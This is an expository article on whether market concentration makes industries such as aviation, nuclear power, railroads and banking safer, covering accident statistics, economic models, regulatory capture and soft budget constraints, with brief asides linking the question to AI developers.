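# Market concentration and safety in aviation, nuclear power and other industries

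## What market structure and safety records mean, and how to compare them

Market concentration is the share of an industry's output produced by its few largest firms. Researchers have not settled whether concentration makes an industry safer, even in industries with long accident records such as aviation, nuclear power, coal mining and railroads. A firm without rivals can spend money on safety without being undercut, but nothing obliges it to. The same doubt applies to the claim that an AI developer without competitors would put safety first.

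### Market structure

A monopoly is a market with one supplier. A duopoly is a market that two firms supply almost entirely, as Boeing and Airbus do for large passenger jets. In a regulated monopoly, one firm has an exclusive territory and a public authority sets its prices, usually to cover its costs plus a return. Electric utilities are the standard example. A state enterprise is a producer that the government owns and directs. It need not be a monopoly, since a state airline may compete with private ones. Consolidation is a process in which fewer owners come to hold an industry's plants or firms. It can go on for decades without coming close to monopoly.

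Economists mostly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Five equal firms, with 20 per cent each, give an index of 2,000, two equal firms give 5,000, and one firm gives 10,000, the maximum. Inequality also raises the index. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which scores 2,600, compared with 2,500 for four equal firms. A duopoly in which one firm has 90 per cent scores 8,200, closer to a monopoly than to an even split. The department's *Guideline 1*, part of the American merger guidelines, classes a market above 1,800 as "highly concentrated", which includes a market of five equal firms. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if two of the five equal firms merged, it would rise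 from 2,000 to 2,800.

A concentration index depends on where one draws the boundary of the market. Suppose ten electric utilities of equal size each have a monopoly in their own region. The national index is 1,000, which looks competitive, but the index within each region is 10,000 and no household can choose its supplier. In *Safety in Numbers?*, a study of American freight railroads, Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal treated each state as a separate market. They had no figures for the miles each company ran in each state, so they divided its total mileage evenly among the states it served. When they counted only the largest railroads, the estimated relation between concentration and accidents changed sign.

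The HHI also doesn't measure ownership or prices. A private company that charges what it likes, a utility under a price regulator and a government's own airline all score 10,000 if each is the only firm in its market, though their reasons for spending on safety may have little in common. A comparison has to separate the number of firms, who owns them and how prices are set, but these tend to change together, as they did in American railroads. According to Shashoua and colleagues, the federal government created a railroad company, Conrail, in 1976, after what was then the country's largest corporate bankruptcy. Four years later, the Staggers Rail Act freed railroads to set most of their own rates and abandon lines that lost money. The number of large railroads fell from over 70 in 1975 to 8 in 2015. Over the same decades, the miles trains ran per hour of labour more than doubled, and accidents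 fell. Comparing 1975 with 2015 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the changes in ownership, pricing or the number of firms.

A company can also buy many power stations without gaining much power over prices, because it may still compete with many rivals to sell its electricity. It would then have the experience of running a large fleet but not a monopoly's protection from competition, so if its plants became safer, that would not be evidence that such protection improves safety.

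### Accident rates and precursors

The most direct measure of safety is the number of accidents or deaths per unit of activity, such as per million departures for airlines, per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for nuclear power, or per million tonnes mined for coal. The choice of unit matters. Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type* explains that Boeing divides by departures because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with other measures of traffic. A coal mine that replaces workers with machines can cut its deaths per tonne while each remaining miner faces the same risk as before.

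Safety records depend just as much on definitions. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million, and eight fatal accidents, up from seven the year before. For the same year, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, reported 2.2 accidents per million departures and four fatal accidents, down from ten, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. The figures presumably differ because the two bodies do not count the same events. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers only jets. It also leaves out the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, because the international group that classifies accidents had not yet determined its category. The aircraft was a Boeing 787, so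 the company's table still shows no losses for that model.

Safety records are also hard to compare over long periods and across countries. IATA counts an event as an accident if, among other criteria, the damage exceeds one million dollars or a tenth of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count has come to include progressively milder accidents. IATA also found that governments completed only 63 per cent of the investigation reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa.

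Where disasters are too few to compare, researchers study precursors, minor events that they treat as signs of major accident risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the best developed system, which it started in 1979. Its staff review plant operators' event reports and inspection reports, and for each potentially serious case they estimate the probability that further equipment failures would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least about one in a million. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes the screening of 165 operator reports for 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found that nine of the other 24 met the threshold. An inspection finding supplied a tenth precursor. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, which is a usable sample from a decade in which no American reactor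 suffered core damage.

The sample has weaknesses, however. Two of the 74 events carry about 65 per cent of the total risk, so a simple count of events can fall while the danger rises. Individual plants' records are also uneven. The South Texas plant had one precursor before 2024, in 1993, and then three in a single year. The count also depends on the regulator's judgement about which events to discard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, a critic's account, found that 52 of the events from fiscal year 2013, or 11.4 per cent, survived the first two screens. Operators supply most of the raw material, so one that reports less may look safer. This matters a good deal when comparing a private utility under outside inspection with a state enterprise whose inspectors work for the same government.

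Aviation has no equally tidy series. The transport economist Savage notes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that figures such as the number of in-flight engine shutdowns can be hard to obtain and interpret. Few people doubt that small failures and large ones are connected. Britain's rail accident investigators wrote in RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) that a string of near misses will ultimately lead to an accident, and pointed to the death of a track worker in Hertfordshire in March 2026. But how often small failures lead to large ones is seldom known, and the rate may differ between owners.

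### Rare disasters

Fatal airline accidents are so rare that the number varies widely from year to year. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists one in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, and two crashes accounted for over 77 per cent of the deaths on board in 2025. The variation is greater in small groups. Turboprop aircraft from the Commonwealth of Independent States had no accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, and because they made so few flights, their accident rate rose from zero to almost 65 per million flights.

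The difficulty is worse for reactors, because a fleet may have had no serious accidents at all. Suppose a fleet has run for 2,000 reactor-years without one. If the chance of a serious accident in each reactor-year is *p*, and the years are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls as *p* rises and reaches 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0015. The record is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.15 per cent per reactor-year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have a serious accident every six or seven years on average.

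The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If no event occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit is 3/*n*. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming operations with no deaths or complications.

The limit is a cautious bound, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the clean record with other evidence, which for a reactor would include engineering analysis and the history of similar designs. One should not rank two operators by their limits either. An operator with 500 clean reactor-years has a limit of 0.6 per cent, four times that of an operator with 2,000, but only because it has run for a quarter of the time. *Estimating Risk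 when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against such comparisons.

It would take several accidents to show that a monopolist and a group of competing firms differ in safety, and no country could sensibly wait for that many reactor accidents. Suppose the two sides have the same number of reactor-years and the same true risk, so that each accident is equally likely to happen on either side. If there were three accidents, the probability that all of them would happen among the competitors by luck is one in eight. That probability does not drop below one in twenty until there are five accidents, all among the competitors.

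Boeing records no hull loss (an aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair) for the 747-8, but the type has made fewer than one million departures. The average for all jets since 1959 is 1.05 hull losses per million departures. At that rate, a type with a full million departures would have no hull losses about 35 per cent of the time, so the 747-8's record does not by itself show that it is safer than average. Similarly, Savage points out that an airline that becomes very careless may go several years before its crash rate visibly rises.

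### Disasters, clean records and fair comparisons

Much popular argument about monopoly and safety starts from a list of famous disasters. Even an accurate list may prove little, because its author chose the cases by their outcome. If regional monopolies run 80 of 100 power plants and competing firms run the other 20, and over thirty years four monopoly plants and one competing plant have serious accidents, then monopolies account for four of the five accidents, but the accident rate is 5 per cent in both groups. Calculating those rates requires counting the 95 plants that had no serious accident, which a list of disasters leaves out.

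Lists of spotless records can mislead in the opposite way. Using figures up to 2024, Voronoi highlighted several airliner models that had never had a fatal hull loss. It noted that two of them, the 787 and the CRJ-700, had their first in 2025, though neither had suddenly become a worse aircraft. A single operator's long clean record is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how many similar operators there were and how they fared.

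Even when everyone is counted, safety can change over time for reasons unrelated to market structure. According to Boeing, the fatal accident rate of the world's commercial jets fell by 60 per cent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. In a simple before-and-after comparison, an airline merger at the end of 2015 would therefore seem to have more than halved the rate, even if it had no effect on safety. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a reform with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. In the invented example below, a government deregulates prices for some railroads but not others. The figures are accidents per million train-miles.

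| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed railroads | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Other railroads | 8 | 4 | −4 |

The reformed railroads improved by 6, but the others improved by 4 without any reform, so the method attributes the remaining 2 to the reform. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out because they are present both before and after. Mountains, an example from Shashoua and colleagues, may both cause accidents and deter a second railroad from building, but they don't change over the period. The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the reform, and even the meaning of "parallel" is open to dispute. In the table, both groups halved their accident rate, so anyone who expects safety to improve by the same percentage everywhere will conclude that the reform did nothing.

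The assumption also fails if the reform went to railroads that had just had an unusually bad year, since these would probably have improved anyway. It fails too if the reform changed the behaviour of the comparison group, for instance because the regulator moved inspectors from one group to the other. Difference-in-differences works best on frequent, minor events. When Shashoua and colleagues restricted their railroad data to fatal accidents, more than three quarters of their observations, each covering one state for three months, contained none, and the effect of concentration was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any conclusion about disasters therefore requires assuming that they have the same causes as minor events.

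## Economic models of safety under one, few or many firms

Disasters are too rare for the data to show how market concentration affects safety, and economic theory cannot settle the question because its predictions depend on the assumptions. A monopolist usually has more profit to lose in an accident than one of several rivals, but its customers cannot switch to a competitor. Which effect matters more depends on what customers know, who bears the harm and how safety costs vary with output.

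### When market structure makes no difference

Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, start from a textbook model in which the number of firms has no effect on safety. Each unit costs *c*(*x*) to make, which rises with its safety level *x*, and causes its buyer an expected harm *h*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If the law makes the firm compensate injured buyers, the firm pays *h*(*x*) per unit. If not, buyers who know the risk will pay *h*(*x*) less. Either way, the firm's profit per unit is the price that a harmless product would fetch, minus *c*(*x*) + *h*(*x*). The most profitable *x* therefore minimizes *c*(*x*) + *h*(*x*), however many units the firm sells. A monopolist sells too little, but its product is as safe as one from a competitive market, and that level of safety is also best for society.

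This result holds only if buyers know the risk, nobody else is harmed, and costs and harm grow in proportion to output. Daughety and Reinganum then change the cost assumption. Much safety spending, such as designing an airbag, comes before the first sale and is the same however many units are sold. Suppose a safety system costs 30 million dollars to design and saves one dollar per passenger in running costs and expected harm. A monopolist with 40 million passengers would recover the cost, but neither of two rivals with 22 million each would, although together they carry more people.

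Rivalry also gives firms a reason to make their products safer. A firm with a safer product sells more, its rivals respond by selling less, and the firm can then charge a higher price. This effect grows as the products become closer substitutes, and beyond a certain point it makes safety rise again. In the model, however, safety never returns to the monopolist's level, and each additional firm lowers it further. Three or more firms with very similar products may still spend more on safety than a planner would choose for them, because winning customers from a rival benefits the firm but not society.

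Total harm doesn't necessarily rise when each firm takes less care. Daughety and Reinganum consider products whose danger grows faster than the amount consumed. If each firm's product carries its own separate risk, buyers who spread their purchases over more firms reduce their exposure to each. If the exposures add up, as with mercury in different kinds of fish, the total expected harm stays the same however many firms there are. In that case, if production also has fixed costs, society does better with one firm and a regulated price.

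### What a firm has to lose

Accidents at reactors and on railways also hurt people who are not customers, and firms rarely pay for all the damage. When they don't, they weigh safety spending only against their own losses.

A firm spends *s* million dollars a year on safety, and the probability of a major accident in that year is 0.10 × exp(−*s*/10). Without any spending the probability is 10 per cent, and each further 10 million cuts it to about 37 per cent of its previous level. An accident costs the firm *L* million. The firm therefore chooses *s* to minimise

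*s* + *L* × 0.10 × exp(−*s*/10).

The firm's total cost is lowest when spending one more million on safety would reduce the expected loss by exactly one million, so 0.01 *L* × exp(−*s*/10) = 1. This gives *s* = 10 ln(0.01 *L*) and an accident probability of 10/*L*. A firm that stands to lose twice as much is half as likely to have an accident.

| | Loss in an accident, *L* (million) | Safety spending, *s* (million) | Accident probability |
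|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 300 | 11.0 | 3.3% |
| Duopolist whose customers cannot switch | 200 | 6.9 | 5.0% |
| Duopolist whose customers can switch | 350 | 12.5 | 2.9% |
| Monopolist shielded from most losses | 120 | 1.8 | 8.3% |
| Social optimum | 1,000 | 23.0 | 1.0% |

An accident might cost a monopolist 300 million, of which 250 million is future profit and 50 million is damages. A duopolist pays the same damages but has only 150 million of profit at stake, because it shares the market and charges less. If its customers can switch, an accident also sends many of them to the rival, which costs it another 150 million. A monopolist loses little if the law caps its liability or it can count on the state to cover its losses.

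The ranking depends on these figures. If the duopolist lost 50 million to switching instead of 150 million, its accident probability would be 4 per cent and the monopolist would be the safer firm. The probabilities are also per firm, so if each duopolist runs its own plant, with its own chance of an accident, the probability of at least one accident in the industry is 5.6 per cent even with the 150 million loss. The two firms would together spend 25 million on safety, more than twice as much as the monopolist, but the public would face a higher risk than under monopoly.

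None of the private firms comes near the social optimum, because none pays for external harm, the damage to third parties. Competition doesn't correct this, since a family living beside a reactor cannot punish the owner by switching to another supplier. A monopolist may do slightly less external harm because it produces less. *Markets, Torts and Social Inefficiency* (2005), an earlier paper by Daughety and Reinganum, shows that external harm can either add to the losses from oligopoly or offset some of them.

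In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2009) argue that liability is largely unnecessary for widely sold products, because firms that injure their customers lose sales and often face safety regulation. Without liability, only regulation would protect bystanders, since they are not customers.

### Reputation

The argument that competition makes firms safer relies mainly on customers leaving after an accident. A firm with a good reputation can charge more than its costs. If it secretly cuts safety, it saves money until customers find out, and then it loses that margin. If the cuts save 5 million a year and customers take three years to notice, the firm gains 15 million, so it will maintain safety only if its reputation is worth more than that.

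Strong competition pushes prices towards costs, so firms have less profit to lose if their reputation suffers. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) shows that when firms compete for market share, the threat of losing their reputation may not be enough to sustain quality. Chen and Hua (2017) find that a reputation is worth less to a firm when it has more rivals or when they sell closer substitutes. However, the legal liability needed to make up for this does not rise steadily with the number of firms.

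Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* is more favourable to competition. In its model, customers see only imperfect evidence of a firm's effort. Rivals give disappointed customers an alternative, and the threat of losing them makes good firms work hard. But customers also leave after bad results when the firm did its best, which eventually drives good firms out of the market.

Dana and Fong (2011) find that a few firms can sustain higher quality than one firm or many. An oligopolist that cheats its customers on quality risks its reputation and may also end the unspoken collusion that keeps prices high. If they are right, a merger that reduces five firms to three could improve safety, and a later merger to monopoly could undo the gain.

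### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Competition ought to work well for airline safety, since passengers fear crashes and can often choose another carrier. As in the example above, Savage models an airline's safety costs as the cost of prevention plus the probability of a crash times the cost of a crash. An airline would never knowingly offer less safety than the level that minimises this sum, because offering more would save money and please passengers. It would exceed that level only if passengers paid for the extra safety.

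In Savage's model with two airlines, one chooses to offer safer flights at a higher fare than the other. Both earn more than they would by offering the same level of safety, because they don't compete directly for the same passengers.

Savage notes that mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records and hardly mention safety in their advertising. His main explanation is that passengers can compare fares and timetables but cannot observe the probability of a crash, so an airline that spent more on safety could not recover the money through its fares. Advertising a lower crash rate might also reduce demand for every airline by reminding people that aircraft crash. If passengers could not tell airlines apart at all, every airline would offer only the level of safety that minimises its own costs. Savage thinks the industry does better than this, partly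 because passengers recognise and avoid notorious airlines.

An airline usually loses little business after a crash. Savage cites a study of American airlines from 1960 to 1985 in which a carrier that had a crash lost 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic. Even at 15 per cent, an airline would need annual sales of 12 billion dollars to lose the 150 million that the duopolist in the example loses to switching. The study may understate the loss, since an airline may cut its fares after a crash to win passengers back.

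In Taiwan, an airline that had an accident lost about 22 per cent of its monthly traffic, and the loss lasted two and a half months on average. Demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by 5 per cent. This is one argument for monopoly on safety grounds, because competing airlines share the industry's reputation and each bears only part of the cost of damaging it, while a sole airline would bear it all.

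### Thin margins

Competition also lowers profits, and a firm in financial trouble has a reason to neglect maintenance, because the savings are immediate, any crash comes later, and bankruptcy limits what the firm can lose. In the worked example, a firm with 100 million or less at stake spends nothing on safety and accepts the full 10 per cent risk. Firms may also cut maintenance without cynical motives. Savage describes the argument that an airline's head of maintenance can hardly resist a request for savings when nobody can say how much risk a particular cut adds.

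The evidence that poor finances cause accidents is mixed. Savage reports a study by the economist Nancy Rose, who used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She estimated that a fall in profitability of one standard deviation from the average raised an airline's accident rate by 7.5 per cent. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level and held only for the small and medium-sized carriers in her sample. A study of 120 Canadian airlines found that smaller carriers with higher margins had more accidents than other smaller carriers, contrary to the theory, but that airlines whose debts exceeded their assets did have worse records. Any link between losses and accidents may also arise partly because accidents cause losses.

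Rose (1992), in *Fear of Flying?*, adds that penalties from customers and insurers may discourage cuts to safety even where regulators would permit them. Savage mentions that managers may skimp on safety to show shareholders the savings they promised from a merger, so consolidation as well as competition can create pressure to cut costs.

### The marginal customer

A monopolist may choose the wrong level of safety even if its customers know the risk exactly. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued that this happens because a firm cannot tell from the price how much most customers value quality. A firm that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as the marginal customer, the one closest to giving up the product, will accept.

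Suppose a safety improvement costs 8 dollars per customer, and the marginal customer would pay 5 dollars for it while the average customer would pay 12. The monopolist can add only 5 dollars to its price without losing sales, so it rejects an improvement that is worth more than it costs. Now suppose the marginal customer is a nervous flyer who would pay 10 dollars, while the average customer would pay 6. The monopolist makes the improvement although it is worth less than it costs. This problem does not arise in the textbook model, which assumes that all customers value safety equally.

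Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, show that a monopolist whose price is fixed always provides less quality than is best for society. It cannot charge existing customers more for an improvement, so it gains only from the new customers the improvement attracts. A utility under a strict price cap is in much the same position. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation, which lets a utility earn a set percentage on its capital, may have advantages in this case, presumably because safety equipment adds to that capital.

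When several firms must charge the same fixed price, quality is one of the few ways left to win customers. According to Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies*, the evidence suggests that competition raises quality where prices are firmly regulated, but the evidence is less clear elsewhere. The article describes a study of seven major American airlines between 1993 and 2013, when fares were no longer regulated. As low-cost or newly merged carriers entered their markets, the incumbents added flights and had fewer cancellations and delays. Passengers notice delays more easily than differences in crash risk, so the finding may not extend to safety.

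### Learning, managers and regulators

These models mostly assume that a firm knows how much safety its money buys, but Savage doubts that airlines do. Accidents in complex systems usually follow a chain of failures, and a company can choose its training and safeguards without being able to predict how often they will all fail together. He also stresses the safety culture that senior managers create, which a cost formula does not capture. Two firms with the same *L* and the same budget may therefore have quite different safety records.

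A large operator may also learn more from experience, but in the worked example this does not always make it safer. If experience lowers the monopolist's risk without any safety spending from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, the firm cuts its safety budget by 2.2 million and its accident probability stays at 3.3 per cent. The probability falls only if learning makes safety spending more effective. If 8 million achieved the same reduction in risk that had taken 10 million, the probability would fall to 2.7 per cent. A firm whose engineers valued preventing accidents for its own sake would probably use more of the benefit of learning to reduce risk.

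The example also leaves out race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work to reach a goal before a rival, which is central to models of AI races. It has no regulator either. If a regulator required every firm to spend at least 15 million a year on safety, all four private firms in the table would spend exactly that, and each would have an accident probability of 2.2 per cent. Any remaining difference between one firm and several would depend on how well the regulator could enforce the rule.

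## Regulators that depend on one firm and governments that rescue it

Safety rules may be harder to enforce against one firm than against several. A regulator that oversees only one firm gets most of its information from that firm, and a government that cannot do without the firm will probably cover its losses when something goes wrong.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firm it oversees rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and have it run for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes and fix prices. These favours are worth a great deal to a few firms, while each voter loses too little to bother opposing them. Some look like rules to protect the public. In the early 1930s,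 Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more. Heavy trucks wear out the road either way, but only those running between stations compete with the railway.

Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry could probably spend more on lobbying, because in a crowded one each firm hopes that the others will pay. But much of his evidence came from trades with many members, such as truckers, barbers and pharmacists. Larger occupations generally obtained licensing laws earlier. When the US government shared out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil consumption, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. An industry can evidently capture its regulator without being a monopoly.

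Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modeled how a regulated monopoly might capture its regulator. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress doesn't, and relies on an agency that sometimes finds out. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can claim to have found nothing. A low-cost firm gains from that, because Congress will then offer terms on which even a high-cost firm could survive. The firm is therefore willing to reward the agency for its silence, perhaps with the prospect of a job rather than money.

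Suppose a firm gains 12 million dollars if the agency regulating it hides the fact that its costs are low. Suppose also that the firm must spend three dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit, because bribes are illegal and favours are inefficient. The firm can then offer benefits worth at most 4 million. Congress can block the deal by paying the agency an extra 4 million whenever it reports low costs. It can also reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence by paying the firm something closer to its actual costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should do both, although the second measure gives the firm less reason to be efficient. Their model does not include safety. If it did, cost-based payment might look better, since a firm reimbursed for maintenance gains little by skipping it.

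In the model, if Congress can do without the firm, it can refuse to let a high-cost firm operate. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one, and the agency has nothing worth hiding. The equivalent in safety regulation is an order to stop operating until the firm has fixed a fault. Regulators can threaten to shut one plant among fifty, even if one company owns them all, but they can hardly threaten to withdraw the company's licence if nobody else can run the other forty-nine.

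### Where the regulator gets its information

A regulator can be captured without receiving money or favours from the firm it regulates. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, describe a regulator that passes on the firm's own information because this is cheaper than collecting better information itself. Their model concerns costs, but it can easily be applied to safety. Suppose a government thinks a plant is as likely to be unsafe as safe. For 2 million dollars, the regulator could carry out a study that is right 90 per cent of the time. The firm offers a free study that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the government cannot tell the two studies apart. If the regulator passes on the firm's study, it saves 2 million dollars, but a finding that the plant is safe will be wrong 40 per cent of the time instead of 10. Both the regulator and the firm are better off.

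Agrell and Gautier's examples come from industries with many firms. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on industry consultants, who estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. Several companies made the chemical, but all of them stood to gain from a high estimate. Rivals are more useful to a regulator when their interests diverge, as when one company has a safer design and would like the rules to require it. If an industry has only one producer, there is no such rival to dispute its claims.

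Insurers can be a second source of information, since they have to price the danger. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that the premiums American reactor owners paid implied a yearly probability of a serious accident of about 0.9 per cent, at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. High administrative costs might explain part of the gap, and insurers might also have thought reactors more dangerous than the regulator did.

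A regulator that oversees only one firm may also struggle to find independent staff. Most experts in the field will have worked for that firm, and inspectors who hope for a job in the industry have only that firm to impress. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of an industry job among the main ways that firms influence regulators, but Agrell and Gautier note that the evidence for this "revolving door" is weak, and that few junior and middle-ranking officials seek or obtain jobs in the industry they regulate.

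Regulators formalize this dependence when they delegate, letting a firm's own staff carry out part of the safety approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, lets Boeing employees certify parts of the company's own aircraft. The firm's engineers know the design best, and a regulator that did all the checking itself would need a comparable staff. Delegation can work while the regulator keeps enough experts to decide which checks matter most and to notice when the firm has done one badly. Those experts are harder to recruit when one company employs most of the people who understand the technology.

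A close relationship between regulator and industry also has benefits, and Reiss (2014) argues that calling it "capture" condemns it in advance. Industry often has information that no one else has, and it is more willing to share it with a friendly regulator. A firm that expects a fine for every fault it reports may report fewer.

### Comparing firms

A regulator that oversees several similar firms can compare their costs. Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposed basing the price each monopoly receives on the costs of similar firms elsewhere. Suppose three regional utilities each spend 100 dollars per customer, and the regulator sets each one's price at the average cost of the other two. If the first utility cuts its costs to 90, it still receives 100 and keeps the difference. The prices of the other two fall to 95, so they have to cut costs too. With a single national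 utility, the regulator can only look at that utility's own costs. If it lowers the price to 90 when costs fall to 90, the utility gains nothing from the cut.

Comparing operators can also reveal unsafe practices. Four unplanned reactor shutdowns a year may seem normal until the regulator learns that other operators average one. Yet rewarding low costs can make an industry less safe. If one utility saves money by putting off maintenance and the regulator lowers other utilities' prices to match, they come under pressure to put off maintenance too. The regulator therefore has to compare safety as well as costs, which is difficult when accidents are rare.

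When one firm owns all of a country's plants, a regulator can still compare it with foreign operators or compare its plants with each other. But the plants probably share managers, training and often a design, so comparing them will not reveal a weakness they all have.

### The case for a single firm

A regulator may find one firm easier to oversee than many. Agrell and Gautier point out that some European energy regulators must set tariffs for as many as 800 firms, each with its own technical conditions. Sweden's regulator, which oversees 180 electricity distributors, adopted a service standard that the industry association had written. Between 1971 and 2004, OSHA's staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 while the number of workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million, or from about 25,000 workers per employee to about 55,000.

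A regulator that oversees one large firm can post inspectors permanently at its sites, while even a strong regulator of many firms may miss the worst operator. After an accident, it is also clear who was responsible. A sole firm can't complain that a costly rule will let a less careful rival take its market. These advantages depend on the regulator being strong, with a budget to match the firm's size and officials who are willing to use it.

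### Capture in practice

People allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, trace one often-quoted piece of evidence to an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while supervising the railroads in name only, and to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records an interested man's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission did.

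In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, in which industry influence makes a rule less valuable but still worth having, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the rule. If a safety rule would bring benefits of 100 million dollars at a cost of 60 million, influence that reduced its net value by 25 million would be weak capture, and influence that reduced it by 50 million would be strong capture. They suspect that strong capture is rare. One chapter of the book re-examines a standard example of capture, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcasting band in 1927, and finds no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision. Another chapter finds that changes of political leadership and public concern affected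 the enforcement of mine safety rules, in addition to the industry's influence.

The shortage of proof is less reassuring when a regulator depends on one firm, because an official who honestly relies on the firm's engineers leaves little evidence, whereas a bribe may leave a record. Moss and Carpenter recognise the converse problem. Decisions may favour industry merely because regulators need its specialised knowledge, and accepting this may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Critics have described both Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident and California's regulator of Pacific Gas and Electric as captured. Both regulated regional monopolies, but two notorious cases cannot show that monopoly makes capture more likely.

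### The soft budget constraint

Even a well-informed regulator needs penalties that hurt the firm. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" around 1980 to describe state enterprises in socialist economies. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can expect the state to make up its losses, through subsidies, tax relief, easy loans or permission to raise prices, and a hard one if it must cover its costs or close. Expecting a rescue changes how managers behave even if none takes place.

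In the previous section's worked example, shielding the monopolist from most of its losses raised its accident probability from 3.3 to 8.3 per cent. A 60 per cent chance of a full rescue would be enough to do this. Public support can also make accidents less likely. A firm that can count on public money has less reason to cut maintenance in a bad year, and it has more to lose if a serious accident would end its privileges.

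A government may be unable to keep a promise never to pay. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why in a 1995 paper on centralised and decentralised credit. Suppose a project costs 10 million dollars to start. A good project repays 12 million on time. A bad one repays nothing on time, but would repay 8 million if its backer put in another 6 million. The bad project isn't worth starting, since it takes 16 million to get back 8. But once the first 10 million has been spent, it makes sense to pay 6 million more to recover 8, so a single large lender pays. Managers who like running projects know this and propose bad ones.

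Lenders can more credibly refuse to refinance a bad project when lending is decentralised. A small lender cannot provide the extra 6 million itself and has to share the return with a second lender. It then has less reason to supervise the project, so the return falls. If the return falls below 6 million, nobody will refinance the project. Managers who foresee this don't propose bad projects. But Dewatripont and Maskin noted that small lenders may also reject good projects that take a long time to pay off.

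If one company generates all of a country's nuclear power, closing it after an accident may cost the public more than rescuing it, even if the certainty of a rescue made the accident more likely. With several operators, the government can let one go bankrupt and have another take over its plants. It can't do this if all of them get into trouble at once, which economists call the too-many-to-fail problem.

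### Banks that governments will not let fail

A firm is called too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage to others that the government will not allow it. The idea became familiar after the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois in 1984. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to charge a risky bank more or to withdraw their money, so taking risks costs the bank less. A small company may have the same protection if it is the only supplier of something essential.

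Banks provide the best statistical tests, because there are many of them and they fail more often than reactors do. But governments rescue banks that are already in danger, so rescued banks would look riskier in a simple comparison even if rescue had no effect on their behaviour. To deal with this problem, Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter's 2012 study of German banks from 1995 to 2006 used regional political conditions, which helped to explain which banks were rescued but, they argued, did not otherwise affect how risky the banks were. When a bank's expectation of rescue rose by two standard deviations, its probability of official distress increased from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

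Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler studied the loss of protection instead. Germany's public savings banks lost their government guarantees after a legal dispute that ended in 2001. Using difference-in-differences, they found that the savings banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, did not. The study covers many banks, most of them small, so it shows the effect of a guarantee but not that large or dominant firms behave differently.

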